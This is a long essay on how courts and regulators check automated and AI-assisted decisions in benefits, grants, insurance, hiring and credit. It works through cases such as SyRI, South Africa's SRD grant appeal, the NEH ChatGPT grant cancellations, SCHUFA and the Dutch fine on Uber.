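Disclosure can reveal errors that ordinary testing misses. In a US criminal case, a judge ordered the release of the source code for FST, a program that estimates the likelihood that a DNA sample came from a particular person. An independent audit found an undocumented step that left out some of the genetic data and overstated the likelihood of guilt. But such orders are uncommon. Cen and colleagues examined all 24 proceedings in which someone sought the source code of TrueAllele, another DNA program, and found that courts refused to order disclosure in 21.

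A court can sometimes protect people from decisions made with secret software without forcing the company to disclose it. Houston's school district used a private company's software to score teachers by their students' progress, and teachers could lose their jobs over their scores. The company refused to give the code even to the district. During the lawsuit, the teachers' expert got much more access than any teacher had but still could not reproduce the scores, because each one depended on data about everyone else. The judge said that if secret algorithms prevented a fair process, the proper remedy was to overturn the district's policy and leave the trade secrets alone. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

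The Dutch SyRI judgment applied similar reasoning to a national system. SyRI (System Risk Indication) combined tax, benefits, housing and other records from different public bodies and flagged people for investigation as possible fraudsters. Civil rights groups sued, joined by a trade union federation and two well-known writers. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law authorising SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The government had not disclosed the risk model, so the judges could not check its description of how SyRI worked. They accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim but found too few safeguards to justify the intrusion.

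*The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) lists SyRI among the systems whose use stopped after a legal challenge. The government did not appeal. The claimants won without proving that SyRI had flagged anyone by mistake, which is unusual and very useful when outsiders cannot see a system's errors. They could also sue as organisations acting in the public interest. That route is narrower in the United States, where in 2026 a federal appeals court dismissed a fair housing group's claims over tenant-screening software for lack of standing.

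The SyRI claimants, though, ran a publicity campaign alongside the lawsuit, and the writers helped them get attention. The case shows that a court can stop a system before anyone documents an individual injury, but it is weaker evidence that a court would do so without public attention.

American judges have also accepted secrecy that the Dutch court would probably have found troubling. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the sentencing judge had seen a risk score from COMPAS, a proprietary program, and Loomis could not find out how the program weighted his answers. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed its use anyway and required only that future reports with COMPAS scores carry a written warning about the program's limitations.

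### South Africa's pending appeal

The largest current test is in South Africa, where about 8 million people receive the Social Relief of Distress grant of R370 a month. The government introduced the grant during the pandemic and required people to apply online. Software checks each applicant against government databases and looks for money coming into their bank account. A deposit can count against the applicant even if it was a loan or a gift from a relative. Kamolane-Kgadima and Matizirofa (2026) argue in *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights* that, without human review, these checks miss how people with informal incomes live.

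Nearly 11 million people received the grant in March 2022. The next month the government tightened the income limit and introduced the bank checks, and the number of recipients fell sharply, then partly recovered. Because both changes happened at once, we can't tell from the fall how many people the software wrongly refused.

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants took the government to court. In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria declared several of the grant's regulations unconstitutional and invalid. allAfrica's *Governments Shouldn't Rely On AI to Decide Who Gets a Social Grant* (2026) describes the ruling as a finding against the automated vetting system itself. Roberts (2026) reports in *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people* that the judge, Leonard Twala, said the system's design had an "ulterior purpose"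 of excluding people. The court ordered the government to accept applications in person, increase the grant over time and raise the income limit in line with the cost of living.

The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. The campaigners told the judges that the databases wrongly excluded people at a rate of 33% and that 99% of appeals against refusals failed (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). These figures come from one side, but if close to a third of the people who appealed had a good case, far more than 1% of appeals would have succeeded in a working system, and an appeal that reruns the same database check will usually produce the same error.

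The government mainly objected to the cost. *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026) reports the government's estimate that expanding the grant as the High Court ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year. Paying R370 a month to 8 million people costs about R36 billion a year. Most of the estimated cost must come from the larger payments and the higher income limit, since in-person applications and better checks would cost much less. The appeal court could therefore accept much of the argument about cost and still rule against the automated checks. During the hearing, judges questioned whether people too poor to buy a phone should have to apply online.

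The court reserved judgment and had still not ruled on 25 November 2026, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). An appeal ordinarily suspends a High Court order in South Africa, so nearly two years after winning, the claimants are still waiting for the changes. The case has also delayed a permanent basic income policy, which many of the claimants want. The social development department has drafted the policy, but the Treasury insisted that it wait for the judgment.

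### What 71 lawsuits add

Famous cases drew attention partly because the errors were terrible and the claimants won. Gules-Guctas's *How Do Algorithmic Decision‐Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail?* examines a broader group of 71 federal and state court dockets, or case files, in which people contested algorithm-based decisions about disability, unemployment and nutrition benefits.

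Gules-Guctas found that the systems went wrong when agencies and their contractors turned legal requirements into code. The failures came from flawed data, poor design choices, and limits in what such systems can do at all. MiDAS treated an unanswered questionnaire as evidence of fraud, which is a clear example of poor design. A formula like Idaho's shows the limits, because it predicts what people with similar scores tend to need, which may be quite wrong for someone with an unusual condition.

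This is good evidence that the failures in Idaho and Michigan were not isolated. It can't show how often automated systems make mistakes, because a case file exists only if someone noticed a problem and sued. In *Naming And Blaming Automated Decision-Making Systems*, Gules-Guctas (2023) used interviews and court records to study how people reach court. Claimants often could not tell whether a decision was wrong, and the agencies' own hearings did little to help them find out. Reaching court depended on their persistence and on having a due process claim. The 71 cases therefore probably leave out many similar errors.

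In the later study, Gules-Guctas calls for coordinated legal, organisational and technical oversight instead of fixing problems after they occur, and does not conclude that lawsuits are enough. That is a fair reading of the cases, since in nearly all of them courts intervened after people had already lost money or care.

### What happens to the system after a win

The four benefits cases that have ended so far had different results. The Dutch government stopped using SyRI. Arkansas had to give up one algorithm and adopted another. Michigan ended its fully automated fraud findings, and Idaho had to replace its budget tool but could keep using a formula. The challengers removed the system in two of the four cases, and in one of those two the state went on to make similar decisions with a new algorithm. None of the four cases ended with better notices alone, although the cuts in Idaho were first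 blocked because of bad notices.

Four well-known victories are too few to give a general success rate. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) covers 30 disputes over government benefits and records how much evidence the challengers obtained and whether they got a remedy. It lists the Idaho and Arkansas cases as having full access and a remedy "achieved", while a challenge to Indiana's automated welfare system got neither. But Californians whom the state had locked out of their unemployment benefits won a reversal without access to the system, so disclosure is not essential. "Achieved" is a generous description of Idaho's remedy, given how long the replacement tool has taken.

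Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, which examines 43 disputes over AI, including protests and complaints as well as lawsuits. They chose well-documented, high-impact cases, which should, if anything, make success look more common than it is. Even so, they found that success was often partial, reversible or limited in scope. They advise challengers to frame disputes around procedural rights, as the Idaho plaintiffs did, and to keep up the pressure after winning. A court can help maintain that pressure if it keeps jurisdiction, but someone still has to tell the judge when the agency hasn't done what it promised.

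## The case for courts: legal rules on who must make a decision

Claimants in Idaho and Michigan mostly complained about how the state had treated them, including its unexplained cuts and badly designed questionnaires. Claimants can also argue in court that the wrong person made the decision, or that no person made it.

This argument suits gradual delegation because the claimant doesn't have to show that the software made a mistake. Suppose a statute gives the director of a benefits office the power to refuse claims, but in practice a risk score now determines the outcome. A claimant who proves this may get her refusal cancelled even if the score was right about her. Judges developed most of the relevant rules long before benefits offices were automated, to deal with officials who let a subordinate or colleague decide for them, or who followed a rule book instead of using their own judgment.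 Many of the rules come from English courts, and courts in Australia and Canada use similar ones. American courts often reach the same results through different legal rules.

### Passing on a power

An official given a power by statute may not delegate it unless the statute allows this, expressly or by implication. A court therefore has to work out whom the legislature chose and whether that person made the decision. In *Barnard v National Dock Labour Board* (1953), a local board had the power to discipline London dockworkers but left this to the port manager, who suspended some of them. The Court of Appeal held that the suspensions had no legal effect. The dockworkers did not have to prove that the board would have been more lenient.

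In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), a case about the wartime requisition of a factory, the Court of Appeal accepted that civil servants can use a minister's powers in the minister's name. The judges reasoned that ministers have far too much work to make every decision themselves and that they answer to Parliament for their staff. It is unclear whether software can take the civil servant's place. A program might be just another way for a department to do its work, with the minister still answerable for the results. But the official in *Carltona* was a responsible person who could think about that particular factory, and it is hard to say the same of a risk score.

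Legislatures can avoid the problem by authorising automation. The UK's Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make benefits decisions as long as an officer is responsible for its operation, and Australia has similar provisions for some federal programmes. Where such a law applies, a claimant gains little by proving that a machine decided.

The closest American equivalent is *Morgan v. United States* (1936), about the prices that livestock agents could charge at the Kansas City stockyards. The agents said the Secretary of Agriculture had set these prices without considering the evidence. The Supreme Court held that assistants may sift and summarise evidence, but that "the one who decides must hear", meaning that the Secretary had to consider the evidence personally. When the case returned in 1941, the Court said the agents' lawyers should never have questioned the Secretary about how he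 reached his decision. Judges now normally presume that officials did their jobs properly, unless there is strong evidence of bad faith. An American claimant may therefore have a right to a decision-maker who considers the evidence, but no easy way to find out whether that happened.

### Fixed policies and closed minds

When a statute gives an official discretion, the official has to be willing to use it in the individual case. Lawyers call a breach of this rule "fettering" discretion. In the leading English case, *British Oxygen v Board of Trade* (1970), the Board could give grants for new equipment but refused them for any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent about £4 million on gas cylinders costing roughly £20 each. The House of Lords held that a body with many applications may adopt a policy so precise that it amounts to a rule, provided it stays willing to listen to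 anyone with something new to say. British Oxygen lost because the Board had listened to it.

A less famous case is closer to the problem of AI recommendations. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), the planning minister refused a company permission to dig gravel on good farmland. His policy was to refuse permission for such land whenever the agriculture minister objected. The judge cancelled the refusal because the agriculture minister had, in effect, made the decision that the planning minister signed.

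If a benefits office refuses every claim with a risk score above 80, it has the same legal problem as the planning minister, except that software is making the decision instead of the agriculture minister. But the office in the opening example never adopted such a rule, and its caseworkers remained free to depart from the score. A claimant would have to argue that the office had a fixed policy in practice, perhaps by showing that caseworkers followed the score 99% of the time. The office could reply that the score is usually right. To answer that, the claimant would need cases in which the office ignored a good point that someone had raised and the score had missed.

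### *Pintarich* and the letter that wasn't a decision

In 2014 an Australian tax official entered information into a computer template, which produced a letter to a taxpayer named Pintarich. The letter appeared to say that the tax office would accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, including interest, to settle his debt. He paid it, but the tax office later told him that he still owed interest because nobody had decided to waive it.

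Two of the three judges in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) agreed with the tax office. They held that a decision normally requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The letter was an outward expression, but no official had reached the conclusion it expressed. The third judge, Duncan Kerr, thought this test was out of date. He pointed out that departments already relied on automated systems for many decisions, and he worried about the consequences if officials could disown the systems' output.

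Requiring a person to think before deciding can work against citizens. In Pintarich's case, it meant that the government was not bound by its own letter. It could also make refusals harder to challenge, because Australia's main federal statute on judicial review mainly covers "decisions", and a refusal that no human considered might not count as one. The claimant could still ask a court to order the official to make a proper decision, which would help someone still waiting for benefits but would not have helped Pintarich.

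The ruling probably applies to fewer automated systems than it first appears to. It concerned a letter that did not match what the official had in mind, and some Australian statutes treat a program's output as the official's own decision. The majority also did not say how much thought a decision requires. A caseworker who glances at a score and clicks "confirm" has arguably reached a conclusion, even if it is only that the score is good enough.

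### The duty to find out

English law also requires officials to inform themselves before they decide. The leading case, *Tameside* (1976), began when a newly elected council abandoned a plan to replace its selective grammar schools. The education secretary could overrule the council only if it was acting unreasonably. He doubted that it could select pupils in time for the new school year, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate, and he ordered it to carry out the old plan. The House of Lords sided with the council. Lord Diplock considered whether the education secretary had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The education secretary knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could select pupils without their help.

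In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Huq (2026) argues that the same duty applies when an official relies on AI. If a recommendation materially influences the decision, the official should make reasonable inquiries into the facts of the case and into whether the system is suitable and reliable. The extent of these inquiries would depend on the statute and on how heavily the official relies on the system. Huq is addressing a gap in UK data protection law, whose special safeguards for automated decisions do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement.

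A breach is hard to prove. Huq takes the test from a 2014 case brought by the Plantagenet Alliance, a group that wanted wider consultation about where to rebury King Richard III. The court held that the public body should mainly decide for itself what to look into and how far to go. A judge will intervene only if no reasonable public body could have thought it knew enough, not merely because further inquiries would have been sensible.

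Suppose a benefits office buys a scoring tool after reading the supplier's claim that it is 92% accurate, never checks the figure, and refuses thousands of people based on the tool's scores. A judge could well find that no reasonable office would have done so. But if the office had commissioned one modest test three years ago, it would probably survive a legal challenge, even if experts thought the test inadequate. The duty is therefore more useful against an office that knows nothing about its software than against one that knows too little. It would have been useful against Idaho, which had never tested its budget formula.

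Paul Craig, a leading scholar of administrative law, doubts that this standard is demanding enough for AI and suggests closer review where important rights are at risk. Huq thinks no new standard is necessary, because an official who relies heavily on a system may need information about its reliability to make a rational decision. Huq's approach is easier for a judge to adopt, but it leaves the claimant with a great deal to prove.

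The best support for extending the duty comes from *Bridges* (2020), in which the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police over its use of live facial recognition in public places. Among other failures, the force had never checked, either itself or through an independent test, whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had refused to share details of its training data for commercial reasons, but the judges said this did not excuse the police, who could not pass on their legal duty. The judges did not require proof that the software was biased. However, they were applying a specific statutory duty to consider equality, so the claimant did not have to meet the high threshold that applies under *Tameside*.

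### The humanities grants

On 7 May 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon ruled in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* that the US government had unlawfully cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds books, archives, museum exhibits and similar projects. Its statute gives a chairperson the power to award grants, but the chairperson must normally wait for a recommendation from a council of private citizens.

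In March 2025 Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh arrived at the agency from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a body that President Trump had created by executive order to cut spending. Neither had experience in government or in running grants. NEH staff had already rated how closely recent grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which the president had ordered agencies to stop funding. Fox then searched for more grants to cancel among those staff had marked as unrelated to DEI.

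He did this by pasting short descriptions of the projects into ChatGPT with a standard prompt: "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The prompt also required a yes or no answer and an explanation, all in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. He and Cavanaugh did not read the grant applications.

Some of the answers were absurd. ChatGPT answered yes for an edition of ancient Roman laws because it "contributes to understanding Roman history and law". It also flagged a project to preserve recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra. The process marked 1,057 of the cancelled grants as DEI. AI was only part of the reason for the cancellations, since several hundred other grants without that label were cancelled because the previous administration had awarded them.

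Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chair, did not know that Fox had used ChatGPT, and later testified that he did not consider AI an appropriate way to choose which grants to end. On 1 April he asked Fox to spare projects whose stated rationale showed no connection to DEI, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. DOGE staff then wrote the termination letters, typed McDonald's signature on them and sent them from an address outside the agency.

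The government argued that McDonald had been the final decision-maker, and McDonald himself said so under oath. McMahon found that the emails and the rest of his testimony contradicted this so clearly that there was no real dispute for a trial to settle. She called his name on the letters a "fig leaf". The government had also told the Supreme Court in another case that DOGE was purely advisory and that no statute had created it. She used this against the government, since a body that no statute had created could hardly have a statutory power to end grants.

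### How the court treated ChatGPT's answers

The government also argued that ChatGPT, not any official, was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. Its lawyers said Fox had used the tool only to highlight relevant context in the grant descriptions. McMahon answered that ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument". Fox had picked the tool, written the prompt and copied the explanations word for word into the lists of grants to cancel. The government could not identify any case in which Fox had disagreed with ChatGPT's reasoning and kept a grant.

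This mattered most for the claim of unequal treatment. ChatGPT's explanations showed that it had flagged hundreds of projects because of the race, sex or religion of the people they were about. It labeled a discussion series on Chinese American veterans as DEI, but not one for veterans in West Texas. When lawyers asked Fox why a documentary about a massacre of Black Americans counted as DEI, he replied that it was "focused on a singular race". He also said he had done nothing to make sure that ChatGPT would not discriminate by race when identifying DEI projects. McMahon held that once the government adopts AI-generated classifications in an official action, they are the government's own for constitutional purposes.

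The ruling does not ban the use of AI. Its declaration rests on three grounds: DOGE had no statutory authority over the grants, the cancellations punished people for their viewpoints, and they discriminated on grounds such as race and sex. If McDonald had written the same prompt and made the final choice himself, the argument about DOGE's authority would not have applied. The cancellations would still have violated the rules on free speech and equal treatment, and McMahon also doubted that the statute let anyone cancel grants in bulk for such reasons. But if a properly appointed chair had used ChatGPT to find grantees who had missed reporting deadlines, then checked the results, probably none of the three grounds would have applied.

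The claim about who decided was also unusual. It was an *ultra vires* claim, which alleges that an official acted wholly outside the law. American courts allow such a claim only if no statute rules out review, there is no other adequate way to bring the challenge, and the official plainly broke a clear legal limit. The grantees met the second condition partly because of uncertainty over whether DOGE counted as an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the main statute for challenging federal agencies. Someone challenging an ordinary agency would usually have to use that Act instead. This was also a trial court's decision, which other judges are free to reject.

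### Finding out who decided

The grantees almost didn't find out about ChatGPT. When a court reviews an agency's action under the APA, the agency must produce a record of what it considered. The government first handed over 27 documents and said the record was complete. Those documents contained no explanation of how the grants were chosen and no mention of ChatGPT or DOGE's role. McMahon ordered the government to look again, and it produced about 3,700 more.

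In 2025, before those documents came out, McMahon had found that the grantees were unlikely to win on the question of who decided. (She had also dismissed, for lack of standing, their claims about the wider dismantling of the agency.) The new evidence changed her mind about who decided. The APA claims had forced the government to open its files, but she left those claims undecided because recent Supreme Court orders had cast doubt on whether her court could hear them.

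Few people who lose a benefit could repeat this. These claimants included national associations with good lawyers, and DOGE was constantly in the news. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), reports that people often don't know that AI is being used in ways that affect them, so many will never think to ask who made the decision. Courts would also struggle to examine thousands of emails in every such case. Language models have already drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies, according to *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Boughey, 2026).

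The court's order required the government to withdraw the termination letters and tell every affected grantee about the ruling. But it did not require immediate payment, and NEH can still end individual grants on lawful grounds.

### Insurers and employers

Private companies generally aren't subject to these rules of public law, but a contract can also specify who must decide. *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna* concerns a large American health insurer whose plans said that a medical director would determine whether treatment was medically necessary. The patients allege that a program called PxDx compared each treatment with a list of approved diagnoses and marked mismatches for refusal, and that doctors then approved the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. According to their complaint, doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds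 on each, which comes to about 100 hours in total.

In March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of the case go ahead, reasoning that refusals without a real decision by a medical director would conflict with the plan's wording. For this ruling, the judge assumed the patients' allegations were true without deciding whether they were. Cigna says PxDx is a simple sorting tool for routine, low-cost procedures and does not use AI.

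If the patients win on this point, an insurer could rewrite its plans to remove the medical director. A statute can block this workaround. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed clinician to make decisions about medical necessity in health plans that the state regulates.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley claims that Workday's software, which many large employers use to screen applicants, discriminated against him by race, age and disability. He had applied for more than 100 jobs through it and was rejected every time. Workday replied that it was not his employer and that its customers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly handed it part of the traditional job of choosing between candidates. In May 2025 she also let the age claim go forward on behalf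 of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

Proof of delegation voided the decision about the dockworkers in *Barnard*, while in Mobley's case it makes the company that received the power a possible defendant. Mobley's theory also covers software that only makes recommendations, since the judge treated recommending some candidates over others as taking part in the decision. This could matter a lot to software suppliers, who would otherwise have good reason to describe every product as an assistant.

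### The official who reads and agrees

A caseworker with proper legal authority might spend ten minutes on a claimant's file, find the software's recommendation to refuse convincing, and refuse the claim. Most of the rules in this section would not prevent this. She has not delegated her power, because officials may take advice, and she has clearly reached her own conclusion, which satisfies *Pintarich*. She has fettered her discretion only if she would have followed the recommendation whatever the file contained.

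The Canadian case *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023) suggests how a judge would respond to a challenge. A man who had been refused a work permit objected that immigration officers used software called Chinook. The judge accepted that software had helped to assemble the material but found that an officer had made the decision. The remaining question was whether the decision was reasonable, and the judge said that this did not depend on whether AI had played a part.

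The duty to inquire best fits the attentive caseworker, because it concerns whether she had good grounds to trust the recommendation. She may have read the file carefully and still not know how often the software is wrong about people like this claimant. Her office would be in breach only if its ignorance was irrational, and it could remedy the breach by testing the software and then carrying on as before. Her decision would also be unlawful if the recommendation rested on a criterion the law forbids, such as race, because adopting the recommendation makes the criterion the office's own. But that rule concerns the reasons for a decision, and it would apply equally if she had thought of the criterion herself.

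The claimant has a stronger case if the caseworker spent two seconds on the file instead of ten minutes, because a court could then find that the software really made the decision, as the patients allege against Cigna. Computer systems often record when someone opened a file and when they clicked, so the time spent may be easier to prove than it was with paper files. An office that wants to avoid such claims can make caseworkers keep each file open for a few minutes. Experiments on human review could test whether they would use that time to think.

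## The case for regulators: using powers that already exist

Unlike a court, a regulator can act without a lawsuit. This matters because most people who suspect that nobody read their file will never sue. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, national authorities can enter an organisation's premises or order it to stop using personal data in a particular way.

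Regulators can also compare firms. Suppose thirty lenders buy the same credit-scoring tool, and each has a loan officer approve the results. A rejected borrower sees only one refusal, but an inspector can ask all thirty lenders how often their officers overrule the score. If the answer is 12% at one lender and 0.2% at another, she knows where to look first, without having to find a borrower who lost a loan unfairly. This is probably the best reason to think regulators suit gradual delegation, because the people affected rarely see the pattern themselves.

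Supporters add that much of this needs no new law, because rules on lending, insurance and personal data apply whether a person or a program does the work. Harker (2026) makes this argument for banking in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*.

### What Article 22 forbids

The best-known European rule on automated decisions is Article 22 of the GDPR. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the idea to a 1978 French law that stopped courts from relying solely on automated processing when they assessed someone's behaviour. Article 22 applies when three conditions are all met.

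There has to be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", but its preamble gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without human involvement.

Article 22 applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing. A company could try to avoid it by paying someone to click "confirm". Europe's data protection authorities addressed this in their 2017 guidelines, which require human involvement to be meaningful rather than token. On that reading, the benefits office can't escape Article 22 by having caseworkers confirm every score without opening a file. But the guidelines don't bind courts, and a regulator would still need evidence of what the caseworkers do.

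The decision must also have a legal effect on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect, and refusing a loan will usually be significant enough. Choosing which advertisement someone sees usually won't be.

Even when all three conditions hold, an organisation may automate the decision in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
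- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests.
- The person has explicitly consented.

An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person get a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

These exceptions leave a lot of room for delegation. A legislature that wants an automated benefits office can authorise one, provided it includes safeguards. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, Article 22 may only secure a human review afterwards, for people who ask for one. Many won't ask, since nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know they had a right to human intervention, according to research by the Dutch data protection authority reported in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo,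 2026). The United Kingdom has loosened its version of Article 22, and the European Commission has proposed changing the EU's.

### When a score counts as a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes. *Case C‑634/21* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA*, began when a lender refused a German woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, the lenders, made the actual decisions.

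If SCHUFA was right, it owed her no explanation of the refusal under the rules on automated decisions because it had decided nothing, and the lender couldn't give a proper one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The judges closed this gap by holding that calculating the score is itself a decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low.

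A company that supplies only a score can therefore fall under Article 22. This makes it harder for a software supplier to avoid responsibility by pointing to the employee who signs the letter. But the court didn't specify how closely a lender must follow the score, so a lender that departs from it in a tenth of cases could argue that it doesn't draw on the score strongly enough for Article 22 to apply.

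The judges also described Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not the affected person invokes it, so a regulator can enforce it without waiting for a complaint. However, the case only partly supports relying on regulators. The woman complained to the data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse in October 2018, and the commissioner rejected her complaint in June 2020. Her court appeal against that rejection led to the wider reading of the law.

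The court then strengthened the right to an explanation. *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), the court's press release on case C-203/22, describes a mobile phone company that refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had to describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the customer could understand which of her data it had used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because few people could understand it. A better explanation might be that a customer scored 590, the company required 620, and she would have scored 640 without one unpaid bill from 2023.

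A company can still claim that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, but it must show the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the claimant may see. This puts claimants in a much better position than in the American DNA software cases, where courts usually refused to order disclosure of the source code. It also gives regulators a role in disputes that a claimant would struggle to win alone.

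### The fine on Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, mainly for breaking Article 22. The case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, took complaints from 171 Uber drivers to the French data protection authority, the CNIL. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the complaints had already led to fines of €10 million in December 2023, for failing to inform drivers, and €290 million in July 2024, for sending personal data outside the EU.

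The latest fine concerns incidents between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud, including taking unnecessary detours and accepting trips without intending to complete them. The systems also suspended drivers whose customer ratings were too low, and removed them permanently if the low ratings persisted. Suspended drivers immediately lost any income from Uber. The Dutch authority found that no human was involved in these decisions and that Uber had told drivers too little about them.

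Uber called the fine disproportionate. Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports the company's argument that few drivers were affected, since it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year out of five and leaves out everyone suspended for suspected fraud, so dividing the fine by 126, which gives an absurd-sounding €6.5 million or so per driver, overstates the fine per affected driver. The authority has not published a total, so it is hard to judge how widespread the harm was.

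The two sides also disagree about what happened. Uber says that it never automated permanent deactivations and that its fraud suspensions were usually brief. The authority says computers sometimes removed low-rated drivers permanently. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, reports Uber as saying it "no longer" deactivates drivers permanently by automated means alone, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that it never did. The Next Web, in *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*, expects an appeal to test this disagreement.

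The GDPR caps such fines at 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Rijo puts Uber's 2025 turnover at about €44.5 billion, which makes the maximum about €1.78 billion. The authority imposed a little under half of that. It used the 2025 figure even though the incidents ended in 2022. Since Uber had grown in the meantime, the long investigation probably raised the maximum.

The delay was much less useful to the drivers. The fine came six years after the first complaint and four years after the last incidents it covered. It also goes to the state, and a Swiss digital rights group is preparing a class action to seek compensation for drivers. Uber's appeal was still pending in October 2026, and the company may never pay the full amount. Rijo cites an analysis which found that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines to date had been annulled by courts or were being challenged by companies.

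The authority says Uber has stopped the violations. It is unclear how much the investigation contributed, because drivers were also suing. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for several drivers in a separate case and found that the human review Uber described was little more than symbolic. Still, a complaint from 171 people led to an investigation covering all of Europe, and a fine this large gives other platforms a reason to check their own systems.

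### Bank examiners and model risk

American bank supervisors have worried about excessive trust in software for longer than most regulators. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on "model risk", the danger that a bank loses money or makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or because staff misuse it. The Federal Reserve's version, SR 11-7, told banks to have each model tested by people who had not built it and who had the knowledge and influence to challenge it. SR 11-7 was never binding, but banks took it seriously because examiners checked their practices against it.

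On 17 April 2026 the agencies replaced this guidance, which had looked like a ready-made way to supervise AI, according to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new version still recommends testing, monitoring and clear responsibility, and it is mainly meant for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Banks will not face supervisory criticism for ignoring it, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). It also leaves out generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself, because the agencies consider these systems "novel and rapidly evolving".

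The new guidance still covers an ordinary statistical credit score but leaves out an AI agent that gathers a borrower's documents, judges them and drafts the refusal. The exclusion is strange because the agent takes over more of a loan officer's work. However, the agencies said they would ask for information about banks' use of AI. Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in May that other risk-management practices should cover the newer systems.

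Examiners have continued to ask questions. *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) relays a Reuters report from June that regulators had begun asking about AI during routine examinations. In September the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026). The OCC's separate framework for examiners (2026) does address agentic systems, including those that make credit decisions. It distinguishes between "human-in-the-loop" and "human-on-the-loop" controls. In common usage, the first means a person approves each action, and the second means a person watches and can step in.

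Bank supervision therefore supports part of the case for regulators. Examiners kept their power to inspect after the guidance changed, and they could ask about AI without a new law. But the agencies also weakened their main written standard, though no court or legislature forced them to. State attorneys general want Congress to do the opposite, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026). Examination findings are mostly confidential, so the public will struggle to learn whether examiners' questions change how banks lend.

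### Medicare's rules for insurers

Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older and disabled people, has a more demanding rule for Medicare Advantage plans, which many of its members use and which private insurers run with public money. The rule, which took effect in January 2024, requires these insurers to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances, including their medical history and doctor's recommendations. Before an insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary, a physician or another health professional with relevant expertise must review the case.

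Medicare's administrators explained in February 2024 how this applies to algorithms. An insurer may use one to help with a decision, but it must still assess the individual patient and not rely only on a prediction about similar patients. Suppose software predicts that a woman recovering from a broken hip will need 17 days in a nursing facility. If she still can't get out of bed safely on day 17, the insurer can't stop paying just because the predicted time is up.

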